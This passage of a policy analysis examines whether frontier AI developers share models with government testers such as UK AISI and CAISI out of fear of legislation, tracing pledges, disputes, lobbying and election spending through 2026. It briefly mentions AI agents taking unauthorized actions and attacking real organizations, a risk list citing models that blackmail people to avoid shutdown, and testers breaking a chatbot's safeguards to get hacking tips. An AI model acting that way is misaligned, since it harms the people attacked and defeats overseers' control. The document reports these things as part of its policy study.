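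The Act may even weaken the threat of a similar American law by making it cheaper to obey. In the earlier hypothetical example, cooperating cut the chance of a $400 million law by 20 percentage points, which was worth $80 million to the developer. If the developer had already spent $250 million of the $400 million on complying with the Act, the American law would cost it only another $150 million. The expected saving from cooperating would fall to $30 million, exactly what testing costs, and the developer would have no financial reason to prefer cooperation. It would also have less reason to lobby against the law, which could make the law more likely to pass. This would not apply to a US law that made developers wait for approval, because complying with European rules has not prepared them for that.

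Enforcement of the EU AI Act could do more than its passage to make the threat of an American testing law credible. If the AI Office examined a frontier model without leaking its secrets or driving its developer out of Europe, members of Congress could cite that example when companies called compulsory access impractical. But if a court ruled that the Office had no authority over unreleased models, or if the Office's evaluators could not do the work, opponents of a US law could cite the European experience as evidence against it.

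## Whether cooperation with testers has followed the threat

If developers let governments test their models because they fear a law, they should give testers more access when a law looks likely and less when it looks remote. The likelihood of legislation has changed several times since the first voluntary commitments of 2023, most visibly in Britain, where ministers promised binding rules and then postponed them. Testers rarely disclose when they received a model or which version they had, so only a rough comparison is possible.

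### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. The official record of the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is worded more cautiously. It names the companies present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and says that tests should take place before and after deployment, but it contains no promise from any company to hand over a model by any date.

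According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had already made a firmer commitment, which was to give the new British institute their latest models before release. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) quotes such a pledge as offering "early or priority access to models" to help build better evaluations. Under that wording, priority access need not come before a launch, and a company can help build evaluations without submitting every new model.

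Fear of a British law can hardly explain these pledges, since Britain had chosen not to write binding rules for advanced AI, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes. The testing institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him there how fast the technology was advancing. After telling him that, they could expect him to want to examine their models. However, the EU was a month away from a deal on its AI Act when the companies made the pledges, so they may also have wanted to impress legislators outside Britain.

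By February 2024 the companies and the AI Security Institute disagreed about what the pledges meant. China Daily reported that people close to the companies had told the Financial Times that no law obliged the companies to change or delay a release because of the tests, and had urged the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that the companies had agreed to testing before release and that the institute was putting this into practice. A developer worried about British legislation would not normally point out that ministers had no power to delay a launch, although these sources spoke anonymously. In May the institute said that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and seen "real engagement" from the leading companies.

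The commitments that companies signed in Seoul that month provided for less access and more disclosure. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how governments take part in the assessment, "if at all". PauseAI, a campaign group, quotes both passages in its account of a later dispute with Google. A company could keep these promises without showing its models to any government, as long as it disclosed that it had not done so.

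### The American agreements and the California veto

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before release, according to Feiner's *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*. California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same month, and OpenAI was already citing its cooperation with the federal government as an argument against the bill.

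The timing fits the view that developers test to avoid unwelcome laws, but of the two companies only OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic cautiously favored the final version, so it had much less reason to try to stop it, yet it made the same kind of agreement. Both companies may simply have been ready to work with an institute that had only recently begun operating.

Neither company visibly cut back its cooperation after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Both were still sharing models when Hersey wrote about them in September 2025. But California was working on SB 53 for much of that year, so fear of the next bill could also explain why they continued.

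The agreements also outlasted the administration under which the companies signed them. Axios had expected the US institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI development under President Trump, but it kept testing and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. It also had leadership trouble, reportedly pushing out a new director, a former Anthropic employee, after four days. For most of 2025, neither the White House nor Congress seemed likely to punish a developer for leaving its agreement, which suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic either found the tests useful or thought the political mood might change.

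Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not announce comparable American agreements until May 2026, although Google and Microsoft had made their pledges to Britain two and a half years earlier. Hatheway points out that the announcement came one day after The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of models before release. The companies could not have negotiated three such agreements in a day, so the article did not cause them. But they may have heard about the plan earlier, and Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials the month before.

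### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented case of late cooperation began on March 25, 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run its own tests. But by then Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap", TIME reported in August 2025.

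Google published a model card, which describes a model and its tests, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card was eight pages long and had only a short section on safety. On April 28 Google added 17 pages of detail, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A Google spokesperson did not answer when a reporter asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

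*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter, published by PauseAI in August, in which sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its safety commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models underwent checks "including by UK AISI". It then told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model.

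PauseAI accuses Google of explicitly breaking the Seoul promise to explain how governments took part in testing. This part of its case is strong, because Google did not explain this even when a reporter asked. Giving the model to UK AISI late did not break the Seoul commitments, which never required government testing. It looks much more like a breach of the 2023 pledge, at least as the Ada Lovelace Institute describes it. Fortune reports that Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate, but not whether it did so before their release, so the late delivery may not have been a change in practice.

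The threat of a British law was fading when Google released its model in March 2025. Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He then became technology secretary, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration. This timing is what we would expect if fear of a law had been holding Google to its promises.

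Another legal pressure had also disappeared. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report the results of certain safety tests to the US government, initially for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Kolt and colleagues describe. Trump revoked it two months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's lapse could therefore reflect a change in US policy as easily as one in UK policy.

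Competition may explain Google's late publication better than either. Google said it was in a hurry, and its rivals also published late. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that February, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. But a company can publish late, or not at all, and still give testers everything they ask for. The British threat had faded for OpenAI and Anthropic too, yet according to Hersey they were building closer relationships with the testing institutes over the same months.

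The government responded mildly to Google's late delivery. In *Google* (2025), a written parliamentary answer that July, the minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected signatories to "stand by their agreements" and that the institute was talking to all the major developers. She did not mention a law. Google could reasonably have concluded that pR and pC, as defined earlier, were about the same in Britain, because its late delivery had led to a critical letter and this answer.

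### Better access in Britain without a law

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, The New York Times reported. The institute published its findings six days later. Britain got this access with no frontier AI law in force and no bill before Parliament.

The EU took longer to get access than the British institute, even though it had a law. In May the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to IAPP. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. If the prospect of compulsion had persuaded Anthropic, the Commission should have had access first.

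UK AISI had more to offer in return. It has about 100 staff, many from AI companies and the intelligence agencies, and £360 million of government money. Its American counterpart, CAISI, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British annual budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The article gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies try to fix the weaknesses it finds and report back.

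CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* also points to the institutes' access to national security information that the labs lack. An engineer at Anthropic might recognize that a model has described a step in making a pathogen but not know how much that step would help a real weapons program.

Developers gain more from outside testing as their models become more dangerous. A missed flaw in a chatbot that writes poor malware causes its developer little trouble. But Mythos was the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, so Anthropic had a strong reason to learn about the model's weaknesses before criminals did. Anthropic may also have welcomed official confirmation that the model was as capable as it claimed, since security experts widely cited the institute's findings.

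The access that developers give private testers supports the view that developers value the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has early access at OpenAI and Anthropic, Hatheway notes, although it cannot pass a law or delay a launch. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to Apollo Research and other private testers as well as to UK AISI. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company could still hope that private testing will persuade legislators not to regulate it.

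Kolt and colleagues propose another reward for cooperation, in which only developers that report safety information would receive what their rivals report about risks. They also list what a government body needs in order to handle such information, including security, technical skill and the legal authority to act on it. UK AISI has plenty of technical skill but lacks that authority, and the developer of Mythos still gave it access to the model.

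The New York Times reports, however, that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. They can attack a finished model for weeks and still not know whether its developer trained it in a way that hides a fault. A developer that shares a model early but keeps its training methods secret is doing more than signing a commitment, but a regulator would probably demand more.

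### Less access as calls for a law grew

The threat of a British law returned in the summer of 2026, after the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and UK AISI's August report on unauthorized actions by both companies' agents. If developers cooperate because they fear legislation, they should have been especially generous to British testers that autumn.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to UK AISI, though comparable American organizations did get the model. According to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials feared that American labs were turning protectionist in line with the Trump administration.

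American policy is a likelier reason than possible resentment of UK AISI's August findings or the restriction of Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. In June the US government had temporarily cut off foreign users of Mythos 5, and Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another dispute over who could use its models. The June restrictions had not prevented all British access, however, since UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in late July. Resentment is a weaker explanation because the same tests had embarrassed OpenAI, which still submitted GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The limit to approved partners also explains little, because Anthropic had restricted the original Mythos in the same way.

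The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether this was an exception or a policy. The launch could no longer settle that question once the White House asked American labs to let US agencies finish their reviews first. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, and OpenAI was now holding back too. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* had already described access to frontier models as moving out of open politics and into national security, after the June executive order proposed that the US government see some models before any other partner.

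It is not clear how much choice the companies had. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that the US administration "blocked" access for testers outside the United States, while other accounts describe a request. If it was a request, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to satisfy the US government, which had recently restricted Anthropic's models, over the UK government, which was discussing compulsory testing. If it was an order, their compliance is little evidence of how seriously they took the prospect of legislation in Parliament.

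British officials reacted as mildly as they had in 2025. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with the company and cited the Astra test, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". Ministers may have pressed harder in private, but they gave no public sign that withholding a model would make legislation more likely.

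On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing had resumed, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that early factory laws had achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833 to enforce them. Britain has expert inspectors for frontier AI but no law for them to enforce.

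Narayan's promise was vague. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that his plans contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Access probably returned because American agencies had finished their reviews, and Narayan's remark is unlikely to have sped this up.

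Pressure for a law has grown since then. In November the Commons business committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session and listed the lack of a legal power to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, the Society for Computers & Law reports. Ministers had seen that access stop weeks earlier. The interruption may have strengthened the case for a law, even though the companies had held back at the White House's request.

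Prime Minister Andy Burnham has been less demanding than the committee. UK AISI warned him in a letter that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He responded on November 30 by calling for a G20 agreement in 2027 that would include independent checks on developers. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks companies to be transparent and offers the institute's help in evaluating their models. The offer is aimed at companies that want good testers, and he sets no penalty for companies that turn it down.

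The institute has its own reason for caution, because its findings are some of the best evidence for a law, but it needs the goodwill of the companies that such a law would bind. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says it is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

### The record set beside the four views

The table compares the prospects for a law with what developers are known to have given testers. The last column refers to the four views described earlier, in which developers think the threat is empty, think it is real, fear the president most, or fear the wrong law.

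| Period | Prospect of a binding law | What developers gave testers | View that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to July 2024 | Low in Britain; the EU agrees its AI Act | Pledges at Bletchley and Seoul; at least one British test before release | Empty threat, for Britain |
| August to December 2024 | California passes SB 1047 and the governor vetoes it; British ministers have promised rules | OpenAI and Anthropic sign US agreements and keep them after the veto | Wrong law before the veto; none clearly after it |
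| January to September 2025 | Lower in Britain and Washington; state bills continue | Google gives UK AISI a model only after release; OpenAI and Anthropic go on sharing | Real threat for Google; empty threat for the other two |
| April to August 2026 | No British bill; new bills in Congress; the White House considers reviews | UK AISI gets Mythos; three more companies sign with CAISI | Empty threat in Britain; the president in the US |
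| September 2026 | Rising in Britain after the summer's incidents | Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1; OpenAI submits Astra; both then hold back at the White House's request | The president |
| October to early December 2026 | Ministers talk of legislating and a committee wants a bill, but none appears | British access resumes, including to a Google model | The president, though a real threat is possible |

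Until the summer of 2026, the British record fits the empty-threat view best. Ministers did not introduce the rules they had promised and responded mildly to a late delivery, yet UK AISI's access improved. On that view, developers cooperate when testing is worth the trouble, and the institute had become a much better tester since 2023.

The institute's loss of access in September 2026 is harder to explain by its skill, because it was as skilled as ever. The loss also counts against the view that developers were cooperating out of fear of Parliament, since they gave less access just as a law was becoming more likely. The White House's request explains the later and larger part of the interruption. It cannot explain Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 unless the company was acting on earlier American pressure, for which there is no public evidence.

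There are too few cases to isolate a cause. They involve about five developers and two testing institutes over three years, and several things usually changed at once. For example, Google gave UK AISI a model late in 2025 and had another under test there in October 2026. In between, models became more dangerous, the US president took an interest in testing, AI agents attacked real organizations, and British MPs began asking for a law. Any of these might have changed Google's behavior.

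The signed agreements are the least useful evidence for distinguishing between the explanations. Google had made pledges at both summits before it delivered Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Anthropic had an agreement with the American institute but no legal duty to Britain when it handed over Mythos. Figures on how long testers had with each model before its launch would be more useful. If British ministers published a testing bill while the White House did not change its policy on access, a change in those figures would be far better evidence of how much Parliament's threat affects cooperation.

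## What developers say, disclose and spend

The dates on which companies shared their models are consistent with several different beliefs their executives might hold about future laws. Policy papers, securities filings and political spending offer more clues. Each deserves more trust the more its source would lose by giving a false impression. An executive who praises regulation that he privately hopes to avoid loses very little. A company that misleads investors about its plans can face a lawsuit, and a donor who spends $25 million fighting a law that could never pass has wasted the money.

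### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

In 2025 OpenAI offered the federal government a voluntary partnership while asking for relief from state laws. By June 2026 it was willing to make some of that cooperation mandatory. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework that would build on the state laws and make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier safety. CAISI would carry out mandatory evaluations of the most capable models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, so the proposal would make access-only testing a legal requirement.

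Such a law might require little of OpenAI beyond the tests it already volunteers for, and would require its rivals to take them too. OpenAI would gain a great deal if the proposal led Congress to decide that officials did not also need the power to stop a release.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's plan for states to pass laws that mirror one another until Congress adopts a national version, which he called "reverse federalism". The state laws would cover safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. Under this plan, a state law that copies California's would help OpenAI, while one that created a state testing laboratory would be a setback.

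In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called in September for mandatory national safety rules that would apply only to the handful of frontier laboratories. He wrote that governments should decide when AI development ought to slow or stop, but he did not propose giving any official the power to order a slowdown or halt. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had declined to support, and said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had led the company to reconsider.

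Anthropic's position is almost the reverse of OpenAI's, because it accepts blocking authority but would begin with private evaluators. Its June 2026 framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposed that large developers test their models for dangers involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Within six months of enactment, each developer would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator, who could use the developer's best models, read its unredacted risk reports and publish criticism. Government testers might later supplement or replace these evaluators.

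Anthropic offered legislators several ways to block or deter a dangerous release. In one, an agency could act if a developer skipped an evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

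The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October relied on the court and narrowed the grounds for stopping a model. Automated research was no longer sufficient grounds by itself, and the danger had to be imminent. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, and that no other department or official could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "more than other frontier labs have done", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

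| Proposal | Who would check the developer's own tests | Power to stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | CAISI, along with independent auditors | No | A national standard would replace them |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Independent evaluators, and perhaps government testers later | Yes, in one of several forms | Congress could displace them only with a strong federal law on the same subjects |
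| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Yes, through a federal judge | Federal law would override some, including California's |

Both companies would accept preemption, though on different terms. In June, Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless the federal system "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". It told Reuters that its October bill represented the framework's proposals, but the bill has narrower grounds for stopping a model and so may not meet Anthropic's June condition.

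Google also asked for preemption in its 2025 submission. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have testing agreements with CAISI, but signing one does not commit a company to support compulsory tests. xAI's Elon Musk backed California's SB 1047, which would have let a court stop a release, while Meta opposed it. Those positions date from 2024 and concern a state bill, so they are a poor guide to how either company would respond to an NSA review.

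### What a public position costs

A company can safely support a strict law that it expects Congress to ignore, so there is good reason to discount general calls for regulation such as Lehane's. Publishing detailed proposals is riskier, because a legislator can introduce them or quote them back to the company. Anthropic has asked members of Congress to let a judge suspend its models, so it would struggle to argue later that any such power was unworkable.

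Endorsing a bill awaiting a governor's signature can also have consequences within weeks. The California legislature had already passed the four bills that Lehane endorsed. But two of them mainly concern organizations that assess or audit AI, and a third covers companies that make synthetic DNA. Only the fourth, on chatbots used by children, would impose substantial new duties on OpenAI's own products. The endorsements are therefore modest evidence that OpenAI had come to accept being regulated.

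The timing may be more informative than the wording. Lehane asked Congress to act "before it adjourns", which meant before the winners of the November election took office. Anthropic was showing its draft to members of Congress about three weeks before the election. The view that developers fear the wrong law predicts that a developer expecting harsher terms from the next Congress would have reason to settle with the outgoing one.

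Both companies had other reasons to act that autumn. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so silence on regulation would have looked bad, and Anthropic said it had been promoting the ideas in its bill since June. Still, a company that thought Congress could not pass anything would have had little reason to write a bill and take it to congressional offices.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

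Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes its business and risks. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the document is 335 pages long.

Anthropic told investors that the measures it advocates could increase its compliance burdens and "affect how and when we develop or release new models" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). A testing law would have these effects, but Anthropic did not estimate how likely such a law was.

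Risk factors are a poor guide to probability because companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Investors who lose money may sue if the company left out a serious risk, but a warning about something that never happens does the company almost no harm. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to mention a harmful law whether they think its chance of passing is 2 percent or 80 percent. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in these filings.

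Anthropic's list includes AI models that blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and technology that threatens humanity's existence. Anthropic also warned that the rules it supports could slow its growth, and that policymakers might not adopt them. An investor could not tell from this whether the company thought adoption or rejection was more likely. After a close reading, thezvi described such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate, with some parts that matter.

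Anthropic wrote in the filing that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures as the basis for heightened scrutiny", while less transparent competitors might face less. If openness has already brought Anthropic extra scrutiny, a developer might expect the same from sharing its models with testers. That is a reason to doubt that cooperation leads to leniency, although scrutiny of one company is different from a law that applies to all developers.

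Several of the political risks Anthropic listed would not require a new law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, mentions the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, the possible return of export controls, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House's framework for testing models before release. Anthropic also feared that officials might enforce rules against it but not against similar companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also lists possible nationalization as a political risk.

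This emphasis may mean that developers fear the president more than Congress, but a lawyer would describe an existing dispute in more detail than a hypothetical bill regardless of which worried the company's managers more.

Anthropic's statements about its own plans deserve more trust than its warnings about Washington, because it could face legal trouble for misdescribing its plans. In its S-1, it told investors that it would probably keep advocating rules that could slow its growth relative to competitors, which would be risky to write if it intended to stop after selling its shares. The S-1 is therefore better evidence that Anthropic wants regulation than of whether it expects any.

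The Engadget article *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* suggested that Anthropic might have timed its share sale to get ahead of a more hostile Congress. This is only a guess, since companies time share sales for many reasons, including the state of the stock market.

The share price also can't show what investors thought of a testing law. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) reports that Anthropic reached a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. A law that cost it $400 million, the figure used in the earlier examples, would reduce that value by less than 0.03 percent. Even if investors were certain of a $15 billion loss, the value would fall by only 1 percent, which would be easy to miss among ordinary price movements.

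SpaceX, which owns xAI, has also sold shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts that offering at a record $75 billion. SpaceX's lawyers have the same incentive to warn of every possible risk, and a general warning about regulation could concern rockets or satellites rather than AI models. Changes in wording between filings may be more useful than any single filing. If a company added a paragraph on compulsory testing soon after a House committee approved a bill, its lawyers would at least have thought the bill worth mentioning.

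### Who paid for the campaign

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The company was promoting its own bill, and it has also lobbied on other subjects, such as data centers in California and exports of advanced chips. A company might hire more lobbyists because it fears a law, wants one, or wants help with something else.

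Campaign donations are easier to connect to AI regulation. Leading the Future, the industry super PAC, began in August 2025 and borrowed its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the plan as raising a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry and helping allies in both parties. One affiliate supports Democrats and another Republicans. A nonprofit arm can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors.

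Reported fundraising totals differ. Leading the Future told NOTUS (2026) that its network, including nonprofit groups, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in federal election filings. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, and HR NEWS reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million.

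These donors are not the frontier developers themselves. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in technology companies and may care more about young startups than about the five or six firms that a testing law would bind. Brockman's donations are more relevant, but they came from his family, not OpenAI. In September he backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Lehane called for mandatory rules that same month. Brockman may have changed his mind about regulation or decided that the money was doing little good.

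Public First, which Anthropic helped to fund, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while the opposing group, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, NDTV Profit reports. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future had a higher success rate, partly because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either group. He has many other business interests, including cars, rockets and a social network, so the total is almost no evidence of what xAI thinks of a testing law.

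### How the candidates fared

The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against treating the result as a simple victory for the industry's money.

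But Leading the Future may have had aims beyond one seat. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future was trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation. If so, donors were warning legislators that they could lose their seats for supporting regulation, a threat that, like a legislative one, works only if its targets believe it.

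Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost in the general election despite $4.8 million in support from two pro-industry committees. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Republicans in Montana and North Carolina also lost after one of the committees spent more than $500,000 on them. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favoring rapid AI development had struggled to turn spending into victories.

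White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures probably reflect cryptocurrency more than AI, since Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, alone spent $166 million on the midterms.

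AI super PACs mostly avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. According to HR NEWS, Sledge's analysis showed that the two largest networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

### Whether spending shows fear or confidence

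Donors who spend heavily to stop a law usually think it could pass. Suppose a law would cost a group of donors $400 million, and they spend $50 million to prevent it. The campaign is worth the money only if it cuts the law's chance of passing by more than 12.5 percentage points, so the donors must think the law would have at least that much chance without it.

Developers' spending on the campaign doesn't show that they still fear the law afterwards. The invented figures below describe two groups that would both find the campaign worthwhile.

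| | Chance of the law without the campaign | Chance with it | Expected saving | Chance remaining × $400m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried donors | 60% | 40% | $80m | $160m |
| Confident donors | 20% | 2% | $72m | $8m |

Suppose each group is a developer deciding whether to accept voluntary tests that cost $30 million. The worried developer might accept, because it still faces a large risk that cooperation could reduce, but the confident developer would refuse, because cooperation could save it at most another $8 million. An observer who knew only that both had spent $50 million could not tell which developer was worried.

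The inference is weaker still if the law would be extremely costly, because preventing it could then be worth $50 million even if it was unlikely to pass.

The AI donors copied a winning campaign, which suggests that they were confident at first that they could win too. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes the AI donors as drawing on that success.

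Leading the Future also wanted Congress to act, so some of its spending may reflect hope for a federal law that preempts state rules rather than fear of a law on testing. Supporting candidates in safe seats fits that aim, because they will be in Congress to vote on preemption even if they would have won without the help.

Donors' spending may not show how much they fear regulation. Regulation was becoming more popular in the autumn of 2026, which should have led fearful donors to spend more, but they retreated from close races, apparently because association with AI money had begun to hurt candidates. A fall in spending can therefore mean that donors think a law is more likely but no longer believe they can buy protection from it. Such donors might turn to negotiating the text of a law, as OpenAI was doing by September, but donors who had sincerely changed their minds about AI's dangers would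 do much the same.

Nor does money spent against a law show that its donors think refusing a test would make the law likelier.

Anthropic's donations are easier to interpret because Anthropic paid to make regulation of its own business more likely. It is very unlikely to be volunteering for tests to prevent the kind of law it is helping to bring about by funding candidates. It might still want to avoid a harsher law, such as Gottheimer's.

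Wilcox's less flattering explanation is that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors, especially those that let anyone download their models. His article is a partisan attack, but the motive is possible. Anthropic's June framework fits it only partly, because the framework would bind Anthropic itself and spare most small companies that release open models. It would cover developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year.

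## Pressure from the executive branch

Several of the political risks in Anthropic's share filing would need no new law, because the president's officials can harm a developer without Congress. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday afternoon, and the company had switched off its two newest models by that night. Developers may cooperate with testers because they fear officials who can act this quickly, much more than they fear what Congress might do in two years. This explanation requires developers to believe that refusing a test makes such a letter more likely.

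### How a mandatory review became a voluntary one

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws in April 2026, prompted the White House to consider testing models before release. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order, and an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May the White House suggested a review like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, but backed away when companies objected, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*.

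Besides companies' objections, a lack of clear legal authority may have been an obstacle to the reported plans. Scaling Laws' podcast episode on the plans, *Rapid Response* (2026), discussed why the executive branch lacked that authority. Without a statute, a developer could have challenged a compulsory review in court.

The draft order that Trump was due to sign on May 21 was voluntary, but it gave the government a 90-day window before release. Trump canceled the signing because of a phone call in which David Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary system would become a licensing system. Trump said he canceled because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein also describe pressure from the other direction. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump-aligned figures had urged him to require testing,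 and a faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order signed.

Trump signed the order privately on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft, but Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the text nearly identical to the leaked one. The important change was a shorter review, cut from 90 days to 30. Developers could conclude that lobbying the president would shorten a review but not eliminate it.

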